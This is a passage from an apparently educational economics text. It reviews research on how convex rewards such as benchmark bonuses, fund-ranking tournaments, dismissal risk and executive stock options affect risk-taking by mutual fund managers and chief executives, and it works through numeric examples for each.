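A bonus for beating a benchmark is convex, but it is not a tournament prize, because its size can depend on the margin. Lee and colleagues model the bonus as the fund's return minus the benchmark's when that difference is positive, and zero otherwise. The manager's expected bonus then depends on the fund's *tracking error*, the volatility of that difference.

Suppose a manager is level with the benchmark at midyear and expects to stay level on average. With normally distributed returns and a tracking error of 5 percentage points over the rest of the year, the bonus will be based on an average of 2 points. Doubling the tracking error raises this to 4 points. A manager 10 points behind or ahead gains only about 0.8 points from the same change. The manager closest to the benchmark therefore gains most from extra risk, whereas in the two-player tournament a trailing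 player will accept worse gambles the further behind they are.

The benchmark can also be the performance of other funds. *Peer Versus Pure Benchmarks in the Compensation of Mutual Fund Managers* (Evans, Gómez and colleagues, 2023) studied 1,043 US share funds from 2006 to 2012 and found that 21% measured managers only against similar funds, 29% only against a market index, and 50% against both.

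A manager whose benchmark is an index can almost certainly match it by copying it. Matching other managers is harder, because their research and current choices are partly hidden. In Evans and colleagues' model, managers whose pay depends on their peers work harder but also take more risk relative to the benchmark. But such pay usually compares a manager with the average of a group, so a manager can earn a bonus without finishing near the top.

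### The threat of dismissal

The bonus has no penalty for a bad result, but the manager may still lose their job. Lee and colleagues cite several studies that found companies were more likely to replace managers after poor performance. Ma and colleagues found that the threat of dismissal seems to replace performance bonuses in some funds where the company hires an outside firm to choose the investments.

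Dismissal can also depend on how much risk a manager takes. Chevalier and Ellison, in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, found that younger managers were more likely to lose their jobs if their fund's risk was far from the average for its group. This applied to both market risk and the risk specific to the fund's holdings. A young manager may therefore have good reason to hold much the same shares as similar funds, even when a gamble would raise the fund company's expected fees.

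Chevalier and Ellison also found signs that fund companies dismiss managers partly to attract new money. If so, a company can try to win back investors after a failed gamble by replacing the manager, who then suffers much of the harm from it.

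## Do mutual funds that trail at midyear raise their risk?

Fund managers usually compete over the calendar year, so one who is behind in June has six months to catch up. That manager may take more risk to reach the top ranks, where most new money goes, or less risk to avoid dismissal. The manager of a leading fund may want to protect the lead. Economists have studied these choices in US share funds since the 1990s. Early evidence suggested that trailing funds raised their risk, but much of it depended on how researchers measured risk. In a recent study covering 24 years, the clearest change is that the funds furthest ahead cut their risk.

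### The first test

*Of Tournaments and Temptations* (Brown, Harlow and Starks, 1996) uses data on 334 growth funds from 1976 to 1991. Brown and Starks also explained to business readers why trailing managers might take more risk, in a strategy+business article called *Compensation Structures in the Mutual Fund Industry*. In their example, a manager earns a bonus of a full year's salary for finishing in the top quarter of similar funds, half a year's salary for the next quarter, and nothing below the median. A manager below the median at midyear has no bonus to lose, and so has little to lose from a failed gamble unless it leads to dismissal.

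For each fund and year, Brown and colleagues recorded the return from January to July. They also calculated a risk ratio by dividing the standard deviation of the fund's monthly returns from August to December by the standard deviation from January to July.

For example, suppose fund L gains 2% by July, and its monthly standard deviation then rises from 4% to 5%, so its risk ratio is 1.25. Fund W gains 12%, and its standard deviation falls from 5% to 4.5%, so its ratio is 0.9. If the median fund gained 7% and had a ratio of 1.05, L is a loser with a high ratio and W is a winner with a low one.

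Brown and colleagues sorted every fund into one of four groups this way. If a fund's standing has no effect on its later risk, each group should contain 25% of the funds. Because both dividing lines are medians, the size of any one group determines the other three. The table shows the shares for 1989 to 1991.

| | Low risk ratio | High risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Winners at midyear | 31.2% | 18.8% |
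| Losers at midyear | 18.8% | 31.2% |

In those years, 62% of losers had a high risk ratio, compared with 38% of winners. The pattern was much weaker earlier. Goriaev, Nijman and Werker (2001), in *On the Empirical Evidence of Mutual Fund Strategic Risk Taking*, point out that losers with high ratios made up only 22.4% of funds in 1980 to 1982, slightly below the 25% expected if risk were unrelated to midyear performance. Brown and colleagues thought the effect grew because the industry was expanding and investors were paying more attention to performance.

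The table compares funds with one another, so it cannot show which funds changed their risk. Losers will tend to have higher ratios than winners if they raise their risk, but also if they keep it the same and winners cut theirs.

### Daily returns and autocorrelation

Six or seven monthly returns give only a rough estimate of a fund's volatility. If returns are normally distributed, a standard deviation estimated from six monthly returns is typically off by about 30%. An estimate from 125 daily returns, which also cover about half a year, is typically off by about 6%.

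*Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Busse, 2001) therefore used daily returns from 230 funds between 1985 and 1995. When Busse combined these into monthly returns, he found the same pattern as Brown and colleagues. When he used the daily returns directly, the pattern disappeared, and if anything the winners raised their risk more.

Busse attributed the difference to autocorrelation, the tendency of one day's return to resemble the previous day's. This can happen when a fund owns shares that trade rarely, because some of their prices respond to news a day late. Daily movements then tend to add up over a month instead of partly cancelling.

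Suppose a fund's daily standard deviation is 1% all year, and a month has 21 trading days. With no autocorrelation, its monthly standard deviation is about 4.6%. If each day's return has a correlation of 0.2 with the previous day's, the monthly figure rises to about 5.6%. A fund whose autocorrelation rose from zero to 0.2 at midyear would have a risk ratio of about 1.21 in monthly data, even though its daily volatility had not changed. If this happened more often to losers than to winners, losers would appear to raise their risk in monthly data even though no manager had decided to do so.

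In *Yet another look at mutual fund tournaments* (2005), Goriaev, Nijman and Werker replied that tests based on monthly returns are less sensitive to autocorrelation than tests based on daily ones. A good reason to prefer the monthly figure is that positive autocorrelation widens the range of year-end returns, which determine a fund's rank, and a daily standard deviation leaves this out. But Goriaev and colleagues did not believe in the tournament effect either, because they had found a different problem with the evidence for it.

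### Funds that hold the same shares

The usual test asks how likely the observed shares would be if standing had no effect on risk. It uses the statistic

Q = 16N(f − 0.25)²,

where N is the number of funds and f is the share of all funds that are losers with a high risk ratio. If standing has no effect, Q exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. In 1991, for example, Goriaev and colleagues had 392 funds and f was 34.8%, so Q was about 60.

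This calculation assumes that each fund's luck is independent once general market movements are removed, but many funds own similar stocks. With 400 independent funds, chance would typically move f about 1.25 percentage points away from 25%. If the 400 funds were instead 20 groups of 20, with identical portfolios within each group, chance would typically move f by about 5.6 points. An f of 31% would be almost conclusive with 400 independent funds but unremarkable with 20 independent groups.

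Goriaev and colleagues measured how closely the returns of 811 growth funds moved together from 1976 to 1994. For each year, they simulated 10,000 sets of returns with the same correlations but no response to midyear standing. They then counted how often f was at least as far from 25% as in the real data. Some of their results are below.

| Year | Funds | Losers with a high risk ratio, share of all funds | Probability by chance, usual test | Probability by chance, simulation |
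|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 160 | 17.2% | 0.01% | 9% |
| 1987 | 271 | 31.0% | 0.01% | 25% |
| 1991 | 392 | 34.8% | Below 0.01% | 4% |
| 1993 | 520 | 18.8% | Below 0.01% | 19% |

By the usual test, losers raised their risk significantly more than winners in every year from 1987 to 1991, and significantly less in 1977, 1978, 1983 and 1993. In the simulations, only 1991 remained significant at the 5% level, and one significant year in nineteen is about what chance would produce. Over the whole period, f was 25.0%.

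However, the corrected test is not very powerful. If chance can easily produce a share of 18.8% in a sample of 520 funds, the test could miss a moderate real effect.

### Sorting bias

*Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Schwarz, 2012) identified another reason for the mixed results. Sorting funds into winners and losers by their returns also partly sorts them by the risk they were taking. If unusually high or low risk then returns to its average, winners and losers will seem to change their risk in response to their standing.

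Suppose 200 funds normally have a volatility of 15%, but in the first half of one year 100 happen to have a volatility of 18% and the other 100 have 12%. The market rises by 10%. The riskier funds gain 12% and the safer ones gain 8%, so the riskier funds are the midyear winners. In the second half, all the funds return to 15%. The risk ratio, second-half volatility divided by first-half volatility, is 15/18, or 0.83, for the winners and 15/12, or 1.25, for the losers. Losers with high ratios make up 50% of the sample, although no manager has changed a fund's risk in response to its ranking.

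If the market falls by 10% instead, the riskier funds lose the most. Their risk then drops back to normal, so the losers appear to have become cautious. The direction of the apparent effect therefore depends on whether the market rises or falls.

In practice, luck in picking shares makes the sorting much less complete. But if 60 of the 100 losers in the rising market had been low-risk funds, losers with high ratios would still make up 30% of the sample, close to the 31.2% in the data for 1989 to 1991.

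After correcting for the bias, Schwarz still found that losers increased their risk in the second half of the year, whether the market had risen or fallen in the first. In *A note on sorting bias correction in regression-based mutual fund tournament tests*, Karoui and Meier (2015) showed that a simpler correction works about as well. Adding each fund's first-half volatility to the regression removes most of the bias, because the regression then compares winners and losers that started with similar risk.

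Goriaev and colleagues had already run regressions of this kind, and their results don't support Schwarz's. Once they allowed for funds moving together, midyear performance had a significant effect in only two of the nineteen years, 1978 and 1983. In both years, the better-performing funds raised their risk more.

Another way to deal with sorting bias is to look for trades that managers made in order to change their risk. Cullen, Gasbarro and colleagues (2009), in *Mutual Fund Risk*, did this with the holdings of 3,142 funds from 1991 to 2006. They estimated how much each share contributed to a fund's volatility and sorted the shares into 20 groups from least to most risky. They classified a fund as deliberately raising its risk if its manager's purchases were concentrated in the riskiest groups and sales in the safest, to an extent unlikely to be due to chance.

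Across all funds, risk tended to return to its average, as Schwarz's argument requires. Funds that deliberately changed their risk showed no such tendency. They did not respond to their earlier returns either, although there was weak evidence that poor performers traded to reduce their volatility. Far more funds traded to reduce their tracking error against the market than to increase it.

Cullen and colleagues looked at returns over the previous three, six or nine months, starting from any quarter, so their test is not strictly a midyear one. Managers who gamble only before the December rankings could be hard to detect this way. But if trailing managers regularly bought riskier shares to catch up, some sign of it should have appeared.

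### Models in which leaders gamble more

Some economists thought the prediction itself was wrong. Taylor (2003), in *Risk-Taking Behavior in Mutual Fund Tournaments*, modelled two managers who each choose between a risky investment and a safe one. Because the risky investment is the same for both, the leader wants to make the same choice as the trailing manager, who wants to make a different one, as in the sailing race.

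Suppose one fund manager leads another by 5 percentage points, and each can hold either the whole market or cash. The market has a 60% chance of gaining 10% and a 40% chance of losing 10%. If the trailing manager holds the market and the leader holds cash, the trailing manager overtakes when the market rises, which happens 60% of the time. If the leader holds the market and the trailing manager holds cash, the trailing manager overtakes when the market falls, which happens 40% of the time.

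In equilibrium, both managers choose at random, because a rival could exploit a predictable choice. The leader holds the market 60% of the time and the trailing manager 40%. The leader takes this risk more often because the market usually rises, and a trailing manager who held it alone could overtake the leader.

Basak and Makarov (2010), in *Difference in Interim Performance and Risk Taking with Short-Sale Constraints*, reached a similar result for a large industry. In their model, each manager can hold shares or bonds but cannot borrow or bet on falling prices. New money is a convex function of the difference between a fund's return and the industry average, so every manager wants to be as different from the average as possible.

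For example, suppose the average fund started the year with $100 per investor, still has $100 at midyear, and keeps half its money in shares and half in bonds. Shares will rise or fall by 20%, and bonds will return nothing, so the average fund will gain or lose $10. A leading fund with $110 would gain or lose $22 if it held only shares, $12 more than the average fund. If it held only bonds, its value wouldn't change, so its result would differ from the average fund's by $10. It chooses shares because they make the difference larger.

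A trailing fund with $90 would gain or lose $18 in shares, only $8 more than the average fund. If it holds bonds, its result will differ from the average fund's by $10, so it chooses bonds. Both managers are gambling on a result that differs from the average, but the leader does this with a volatile fund and the trailing manager with a completely safe one.

Basak and Makarov argue that Busse's results are consistent with a tournament, although Busse took them as evidence against one. Their model's prediction depends on managers caring a lot about attracting new money and little about risk. More cautious managers in the model choose almost the same portfolio whatever their midyear standing.

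Chen and Pennacchi (2009) also note that a fund can gamble by being unusually safe. They found that trailing funds raised their tracking error but not necessarily their total volatility. If a fund copies an index with a volatility of 16% and then moves half its money into cash, its volatility falls to 8%, but its tracking error rises from zero to 8%. The manager is betting that the market will fall. Basak, Pavlova and Shapiro likewise show in *Optimal Asset Allocation and Risk Shifting in Money Management* that a manager who gambles to beat a benchmark may raise or lower the fund's volatility, depending on the manager's risk tolerance.

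These models make the simple comparison of winners with losers much less informative, because some version of tournament theory now fits almost any outcome, whether losers raise their volatility more, winners do, or the two groups don't differ. A useful test needs a more specific prediction, such as how risk changes with market conditions, the size of a lead or the terms of a manager's contract.

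### Fear of dismissal

Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele (2008) predicted in *Employment Risk, Compensation Incentives and Managerial Risk Taking* that trailing managers would take more risk in rising markets and less in falling ones. When the market rises, investors put a lot of new money into funds, so reaching the top ranks pays well. Companies also open new funds, and dismissed managers can find other jobs. When the market falls, even the best funds attract little money. Companies close weak funds and dismiss more managers, and few others are hiring.

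One study tested this with 18,924 yearly observations of US stock funds from 1980 to 2003. It used each fund's holdings to measure the risk that managers intended to take, because realized volatility can change unexpectedly even when a manager does nothing. As predicted, midyear losers increased their risk more than winners in rising markets and less than winners in falling ones. The difference was larger when the market rose or fell more.

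This could explain why earlier studies disagreed, since they covered different years. But sorting bias produces the same pattern. In a rising market, the losers tend to be funds that were taking little risk, and their risk then rises back to normal. In a falling market, the opposite happens. Measuring risk from holdings doesn't solve the problem, because Cullen and colleagues found the same return to average in holdings data.

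Schwarz found that the state of the market made no difference after he corrected for sorting bias, which is further reason for doubt. Managers may well become more cautious when their jobs are at risk, but the difference between rising and falling markets is not strong evidence that they do.

### The 1999–2022 data

The lock-in model of Chen and colleagues predicts that only leaders with a large enough lead will change their risk at midyear.

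Chen and colleagues tested this with daily returns for the same 58,419 yearly observations, from 1999 to 2022, that they used to measure investor flows. They treated each of the 12 fund categories, such as large growth companies or small value companies, as a separate contest each year, for a total of 288 contests. They defined leaders as the top fifth of a category at the end of June and trailing funds as the bottom fifth. They subtracted each fund's annualized volatility in the first half of the year from its volatility in the second half.

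In a typical year, volatility fell by 1.98 percentage points among funds in the middle of the ranking. It fell by 0.42 points more among leaders and by 0.34 points more among trailing funds. These are small changes for funds with an average volatility of 20%.

On these figures, leaders and trailing funds differed by 0.08 points, which is small next to the standard error of 0.20 on the estimate for leaders alone. The gap is clearer after removing the part of each fund's returns that came from the overall market, small companies, cheap shares or shares that had recently risen. Compared with the middle group, the remaining volatility fell by 0.56 points more among leaders and 0.12 points more among trailing funds.

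A leader's volatility fell by a further 0.63 points for each extra percentage point it was above the top-fifth cut-off. Chen and colleagues give the example of a fund 10 points further ahead, which would cut its volatility by an extra 6.3 points, but very few leads are that large. The median leader was only 1.5 points above the cut-off, and a fund with a larger lead than 95% of leaders was 3.4 points above it. The difference between those two leads implies an extra cut of about 1.2 points.

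Chen and colleagues also repeated the analysis with later dividing dates. The table shows how much each group's total volatility changed relative to the middle group, in percentage points. For each row, they ranked funds by their returns up to the given month and compared volatility from January to June with volatility from the start of that month to the end of December.

| Second period starts in | Top 5% | Next 5% | Next 10% | Bottom fifth |
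|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | −1.90 | +0.01 | +0.10 | −0.34 |
| September | −1.96 | −0.42 | +0.06 | −0.11 |
| November | −2.25 | −0.94 | −0.10 | +0.20 |
| December | −2.27 | −1.14 | −0.11 | +0.09 |

The leaders' average cut in risk at midyear comes entirely from the top 5% of funds, since the other leaders did not cut their risk relative to the middle group. By December, funds in the next 5% were cutting risk too. This fits the model well, because a smaller lead is safe when rivals have less time to overtake.

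Trailing funds cut their risk by less as the year went on, and in November they raised it slightly. That increase disappears after adjusting for the market and the three kinds of shares, so it came from more exposure to broad market movements rather than bets on individual companies.

Funds that trailed at midyear cut their risk, contrary to the model, in which they should keep taking maximum risk. The cut was 0.20 points larger for each percentage point they trailed by. Chen and colleagues suggest that managers' fear of dismissal may be responsible, and they accept that their model is incomplete.

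Sorting bias could also explain part of the pattern. A fund usually needs an unusual portfolio to finish far above or below similar funds. If the risk of such funds later returns to normal, both leaders and trailing funds will appear to cut risk, and those furthest from similar funds will appear to cut it most. Chen and colleagues reply that sorting bias doesn't explain why the size of the gap mattered three times as much for leaders as for trailing funds.

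The asymmetry is suggestive, but the estimates are imprecise. The 0.43-point difference between 0.63 and 0.20 has a standard error of about 0.28 if the two estimates are independent, so chance could plausibly produce it. The regressions also omit first-half volatility, which Karoui and Meier recommend including. Locking in a lead is a good explanation for the behavior of the top 5%, but these results do not rule out a simple return to normal risk.

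Brown and colleagues found that losers' risk rose relative to winners' and concluded that losers were gambling. If Chen and colleagues are right, this result needs a different interpretation, because the most successful funds could have produced it by reducing their own risk.

### Tests based on managers' contracts

Lee and colleagues thought researchers had been looking at the wrong ranking. They predicted that funds slightly ahead of or slightly behind their benchmark at midyear would raise their risk the most, because a bonus for beating a benchmark makes extra volatility most valuable close to that benchmark.

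A study of 3,265 US share funds from 2000 to 2013 used the funds' published descriptions of how they paid their managers. As predicted, the closer a fund was to its benchmark at midyear, the more its volatility rose afterwards. This held when the researchers left out any single year of data and when they applied Schwarz's method for dealing with sorting bias.

Funds whose managers' bonuses were tied to a clear benchmark shifted their risk the most, while funds that did not pay for performance showed no such shift. Lee and colleagues found the same difference when they matched funds that paid for performance with similar ones that did not. When they replaced each fund's benchmark with a random one, the effect disappeared.

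Autocorrelation and sorting bias cannot easily explain the results of these checks, because both should affect funds regardless of how they pay their managers. But matching cannot control for every difference between funds. Companies that pay for performance may hire managers who are more willing to take risks, and published descriptions of contracts may not reveal this.

Once Lee and colleagues accounted for distance from the benchmark, a fund's return relative to the median of similar funds had no significant effect on its risk. This may be another reason why earlier studies found mixed results. If funds just above and just below the median both raise their risk, a comparison of winners with losers will show little or no difference.

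The exception was among the funds with the largest increases in risk, where very poor performance went with even more risk. Lee and colleagues interpret this as managers trying to save their jobs. Kempf and colleagues had considered this possibility but thought most managers would avoid such a gamble, because a disastrous result could prevent them from ever finding another job in the industry. Both views can be true if a few desperate managers gamble while most trailing managers become more cautious.

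Managers who had their own money in the fund shifted risk less, as we would expect if they shared the losses. Funds whose holdings differed more from their benchmark shifted risk more.

### What risk-shifting costs investors

In *Risk Shifting and Mutual Fund Performance*, Huang, Sialm and Zhang (2011) measured changes in risk from funds' holdings and found that funds that increased their risk later did worse than funds that kept it stable. Funds with more to gain from risk-shifting were more likely to increase their risk, and they did particularly badly afterwards. If managers had raised risk because good investments had become available, investors should have benefited, so Huang and colleagues concluded that the managers were probably serving their own interests.

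Lee and colleagues used the same method to estimate that risk-shifting linked to managers' contracts costs investors about $26 billion a year. This figure is best read as an upper estimate, because less skilled managers may be both more likely to gamble and more likely to pick bad shares. In that case, their investors would have lost some of this money even if the funds' risk had stayed the same.

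Some funds may also gamble all year. In *Mutual Fund Strategy*, Chalmers and Dayani (2026) distinguish funds that "swing for the fences" from funds that "bat for average". The first kind hold shares whose returns are far above or far below those of similar shares, while the second look for consistent, moderate performers. Chalmers and Dayani find that funds choose these strategies deliberately and keep to them for a long time. Funds that swing for the fences attract more new money, especially when they mention particular shares in their reports to investors. They also charge higher fees and take more risk, but their risk-adjusted returns are no higher.

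A midyear test compares a fund's risk with its own risk a few months earlier, so it would miss a fund that takes large gambles all year. Convex rewards may therefore affect which strategy a fund initially adopts more than what its manager does after June.

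## Stock options and executive risk-taking

A convex reward can encourage gambling even when there is no competitor to beat. The best-known example is the stock option, a call option that lets an executive buy the company's shares at a fixed exercise price. According to *How do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?* (Shue and Townsend, 2017), options made up about half the pay of chief executives at the largest US companies by the end of the 1990s. Their share later fell to a little over a fifth.

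### Gambling without rivals

Suppose a company's share price and the exercise price of its chief executive's options are both 100. The executive can start a project that has an even chance of moving the share price to 130 or to 60. The average outcome is 95, so shareholders lose 5 per share on average. Each option pays nothing if the price stays at 100, but with the project it pays 30 half the time, or 15 on average. An executive who holds only options and cares only about average pay will start the project.

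The option's payout does not depend on how far the price falls if the project fails. A project leading to a price of 130 or 90 would gain shareholders 10 on average, but the option's expected payout would still be 15, so the executive has no reason to prefer this project to the bad one.

Shareholders of a heavily indebted company hold a similar claim. Suppose a company is worth 100 and owes its lenders 100, so its shares would be worth nothing if the debt fell due today. With the project, the company is worth either 130 or 60. Shareholders receive 30 or nothing, an average gain of 15, while lenders receive 100 or 60, an average loss of 20. Jensen and Meckling (1976) analysed this conflict between shareholders and lenders. Shue and Townsend trace the question of how options affect executives back to the same paper.

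Economists measure an option's reward for risk by its *vega*, the change in its value when the volatility of the share price rises by a set amount, usually one percentage point. Its *delta* is the change in its value when the share price rises by 1%. The table gives both for an option with an exercise price of $100 and five years to run, calculated with the Black–Scholes formula assuming volatility of 29% a year, no interest and no dividends.

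| Share price | Delta: gain if the share price rises 1% | Vega: gain if volatility rises one point |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $0.11 | $0.34 |
| $100 | $0.63 | $0.85 |
| $200 | $1.84 | $0.68 |

At a share price of $100, an executive with 100,000 of these options would gain about $85,000 if volatility rose from 29% to 30%.

### Why options can make executives more cautious

These figures are for an executive who is indifferent to risk. Few executives are, because much of their wealth and their future career depend on one company. *Can Employee Stock Options Contribute to Less Risk-Taking?* (2019) points out that options add to this exposure, because executives cannot sell them or easily hedge them.

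Ross (2004) separated two opposing effects of options on an executive's willingness to take risks. The convexity effect, described above, encourages risk-taking because the executive gains from a rise in the share price but doesn't bear the loss from a fall below the exercise price. The magnification effect can discourage it. Options make the executive's wealth move more with the share price (delta), so a cautious executive may want the share price to move less.

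For example, suppose an executive has $1 million in savings and would feel losing half their wealth as strongly as doubling it. The share price is $115, the exercise price of the options is $100, and a project is equally likely to raise or lower the share price by $20. With 10,000 options, the executive has $1.15 million now and would end up with either $1.35 million or $1 million, so the project is just worth taking. With 50,000 options, the executive has $1.75 million now and would end up with either $2.75 million or $1 million. The executive would then turn the project down, although the project and the exercise price are the same.

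If the share price starts at 130, the option pays out at both 110 and 150, so the executive bears the full loss as well as the full gain. Convexity therefore doesn't make this project more attractive, and the executive turns it down with either number of options.

Carpenter (2000), in *Does Option Compensation Increase Managerial Risk Appetite?*, modeled a risk-averse manager with much more freedom, who can adjust the riskiness of the assets at any time until the option expires. The option ends up either deep in the money or worthless.

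The lecture notes *Managerial Risk Incentives* give the full argument. The manager's options pay hardly more if the stock finishes slightly above the exercise price than if it finishes at zero, so the manager would rather gamble between zero and a price well above the exercise price. The upper price is where a further gain stops being worth the extra risk of ending up with nothing.

If the executives in the example could make any fair bet on the share price, starting from 100, the one with 10,000 options would gamble until the price reached either zero or about 272. The one with 50,000 would gamble until it reached either zero or about 191. Both take very large risks, but the larger holding reduces the standard deviation of the final price from about 131 to 96 because its owner needs a smaller rise to become rich. Carpenter proved that a wide range of risk-averse managers choose lower volatility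 when they are granted more options.

Carpenter also found that a manager with options sometimes takes less risk than they would with their own money. This can happen when the share price is well above the exercise price and the option is close to expiry. If the share price is 130 and the exercise price is 100, a 10% fall in the share price reduces the option's payout by 43%. A manager whose pay is mostly options can offset this added risk by choosing safer assets.

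The incentive to take risks is strongest when the share price is far below the option's exercise price. A modest gamble would leave the option worthless even if it succeeded, and the manager has almost nothing to lose from a large one. In the earlier table, an extra point of volatility is worth about a third as much as a 1% rise in the share price when the price is $200, but three times as much when it is $50. In Carpenter's model, the manager increases volatility without limit as the value of the assets approaches zero.

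These results depend on the manager being unable to hedge. A manager who could sell an equivalent option elsewhere would avoid the magnification effect and want as much volatility as possible. When the option is very far from expiring, the manager starts with nearly the same volatility as someone without an option, much as a trailing competitor has little reason to gamble early in a long contest.

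In Carpenter's model, the manager also keeps the same savings however badly the gamble goes. A model by Drechsler in the same lecture notes adds the threat of dismissal. In it, a hedge fund manager earns a bonus whenever the fund passes its previous peak and loses the job if the fund falls too far below that peak. As the fund nears this limit, the manager cuts risk if dismissal would mean losing a lot of income, but takes more risk if it would be easy to earn as much elsewhere. An executive whose options have become nearly worthless might therefore either gamble or concentrate on keeping the job.

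### Evidence from the timing of grants

Theory allows either result, so only evidence can show which effect is larger. Comparing companies that grant many options with those that grant few doesn't settle it, because a board whose company has promising but risky projects may grant more options to encourage executives to pursue them. The company would then be volatile partly because of the projects.

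Shue and Townsend avoided this problem by studying when grants increased. They used data on chief executives of about 1,500 large and medium-sized US companies from 1992 to 2010. Many boards set option grants for several years at a time, usually two. A fixed-value plan gives the executive options worth the same amount each year, while a fixed-number plan gives the same number of options each year.

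Fixed-value grants tend to stay level and then jump when a new plan begins. An executive might press for an early new plan when business is going well, so Shue and Townsend predicted each starting date from the length of the previous plan instead of using the actual date. If plans began in 1990 and 1992, for example, they predicted that the next would begin in 1994. In 90% of cases, a plan was the same length as the one before it. In predicted starting years, the value of new options rose about 15 percentage points more than in other years.

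Share volatility rose in the same years. The estimates imply that a 10% increase in new options raised volatility by about 1.1 percentage points, or 3.8% of the median of 29%.

Shue and Townsend also compared the two kinds of plan while they were running. In their example, an executive receives 28,128 options worth $1 million. If the share price rises by 20% in each of the next two years, a fixed-number plan grants options worth $1.2 million and then $1.44 million, because a new option on a higher-priced share is worth more. A fixed-value plan grants fewer options each year to keep each grant worth $1 million. When a whole industry's shares rise, executives on fixed-number plans therefore receive a windfall that similar executives on fixed-value plans don't.

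Volatility rose more at the companies whose executives received the windfall. From this comparison, Shue and Townsend estimated that a 10% increase in new options raised volatility by 2.8% to 4.2%, depending on the period over which they measured it.

In both comparisons, companies whose executives received more options took on more debt, which accounted for about 45% of the rise in volatility. Debt magnifies shareholders' gains and losses. If a company has assets of 100 and debts of 20, a 10% fall in the assets reduces the shareholders' stake by 12.5%. With debts of 40, the same fall reduces it by 16.7%. The estimated effects on investment were too imprecise to tell whether riskier projects explained much of the rest of the rise.

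Shue and Townsend tested each of the different assumptions behind the comparisons. If some other yearly cycle were responsible, risk should also have risen when a new plan was due but the grant didn't increase, and it did not. Companies also didn't announce more products or replace more chief executives in years when a new plan was due. In years outside their plans, executives with the two kinds of plan responded similarly to industry returns.

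The effect was three to five times as large when the new grant was large relative to the options an executive already held. This fits Ross's theory, because an executive with a large existing holding is already heavily exposed to the share price. The results therefore apply mainly to new options whose exercise price equals the current share price, as it did for nearly all the options granted, and apply less to an executive who already has a large gain.

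The estimates do not explain risk-taking across the whole economy. Option pay grew enormously over the period, but the average volatility and debt of large US companies stayed about the same. Shue and Townsend suggest that other pressures may have made executives more cautious while options encouraged them to take risks.

### The 2005 accounting change

Other economists studied what happened when companies cut options. Until 2005, a US company could value an option at the amount by which the share price exceeded the exercise price on the day of the grant. This was zero for an option granted at the current share price, so most companies reported no cost. An accounting rule called FAS 123R then required them to report a realistic value. In the example above, the reported cost of a grant of 100,000 options would have risen from zero to about $2.5 million.

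The rule made options less attractive for a reason unrelated to how much risk a company needed. Hayes, Lemmon and Qiu, in *Stock Options and Managerial Incentives for Risk Taking*, estimated that options fell by about 17 percentage points as a share of chief executives' pay. Companies replaced them with bonuses, shares and long-term awards, so vega fell significantly while delta changed much less. This should have been a good test, because a fall in vega alone removes the convexity effect without reducing the magnification effect. But Hayes and colleagues found little evidence that companies became less volatile or invested and borrowed more cautiously.

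They also found that the companies facing the largest accounting charges cut options the most, whether or not they had much to gain from risk-taking. They concluded that many boards had been granting options more because the options looked free than to encourage risk-taking.

In *The Causal Effect of Option Pay on Corporate Risk Management*, Bakke, Mahmudi and colleagues (2013) studied oil and gas producers from 2003 to 2007 and reached a different conclusion. These companies can hedge with contracts that fix the price of oil they have yet to sell, so an executive who wants less risk can reduce it without closing a well or repaying a loan.

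Bakke and colleagues studied companies that the rule forced to report the full cost of options. They compared them with companies that had not paid their chief executives in options and with companies that had already chosen to report the full cost. Before the rule, the affected companies hedged about 22% of their production on average. Afterwards, their hedged share rose by 13.6 percentage points more than that of companies without options. The sample was small, but comparing similar companies in one industry makes it less likely that a change in energy markets explains the result.

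When Bakke and colleagues applied methods like those of Hayes and colleagues to their own sample, they found similar results, so the oil companies do not seem to have been unusual. Bakke and colleagues suggest that their hedging results differ from those of Hayes and colleagues partly because a company can change its hedging overnight but may need years to change its debts or factories.

In *CEO Compensation Incentives and Playing It Safe*, Carline, Pryshchepa and Wang treated each company as a portfolio of business segments and estimated its risk from the share returns of companies that operate only in the same industries as those segments. If a company closes a risky software division and opens a safe food business of the same size, its total investment doesn't change but its estimated risk falls.

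Total risk fell by about 8% more at companies whose option costs had been above the median than at the rest. Carline and colleagues put the declines in the different kinds of risk at 19% to 28% of their earlier averages, so the 8% is probably a change in percentage points. Executives reduced risk by opening safer lines of business and closing riskier ones. Spending on research, equipment and acquisitions did not change significantly, and cash reserves fell, so neither research spending nor cash reserves would have revealed the executives' caution.

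The new segments also had poorer growth prospects, which suggests that options had been encouraging some risks that were good for shareholders. The usual argument for granting options is that they encourage such risks. Shareholders can spread their money over many companies, but an executive who can't may turn down a risky project that is profitable on average.

The segment measure misses any change in risk within an industry, such as a drug company abandoning its most speculative research. Companies that used options heavily also differed from other companies before 2005 and might have moved into safer businesses anyway.

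Shue and Townsend doubt that FAS 123R can isolate the effect of options, because companies replaced them with other rewards that also affect risk-taking. Some of these were shares that executives receive only if the company reaches a performance target, so their payoff is convex, much like an option's. By 2008, nearly 40% of share-based awards had such conditions. If some boards replaced one convex reward with another, executives' incentives changed less than the fall in options implies, and a study could easily find no effect. Bakke and colleagues checked for these awards and found few in their sample.

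Share volatility is a noisy measure of executives' risk-taking because it responds to the whole market and to how much a company discloses. It is also an input in calculating vega, so the two can be linked even if executives do nothing. Carline and colleagues cite Armstrong and Vashishtha (2012), who found that vega encouraged risk shared with the wider market but not risk specific to the company. An option holder gains just as much from a rise in the share price if other companies' shares rise too, whereas in a contest against rivals, shared luck largely cancels out.

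Hayes and colleagues showed that cutting options did not greatly change companies' overall investment and borrowing. Their result is weaker evidence that executives' attitude to risk stayed the same, because the later studies found changes in decisions that those totals don't capture.

### More big losses than big gains

If options encourage risk, company results should be more extreme in both directions. In *Swinging for the fences* (2007), Sanders and Hambrick found that chief executives with more options made larger investments, and that their companies had more very good and very bad results. The very bad results were more common than the very good ones.

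A mean-preserving spread alone would not produce more big losses than big gains. But an option holder can also gain from gambles that lose money on average, like the project that leads to 130 or 60, and has no reason to limit the size of the loss. Alternatively, boards may grant more options at companies with uncertain prospects, some of which would have done badly under any executive. The study by Carline and colleagues suggests the opposite about whether shareholders benefit, so options may encourage both risks executives should take and risks they shouldn't.

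### Pay gaps and promotion

An option pays according to the company's own share price rather than a ranking, so it is not a tournament prize. Executives do compete for rank when they want to become chief executive, like the vice-presidents in Lazear and Rosen's model.

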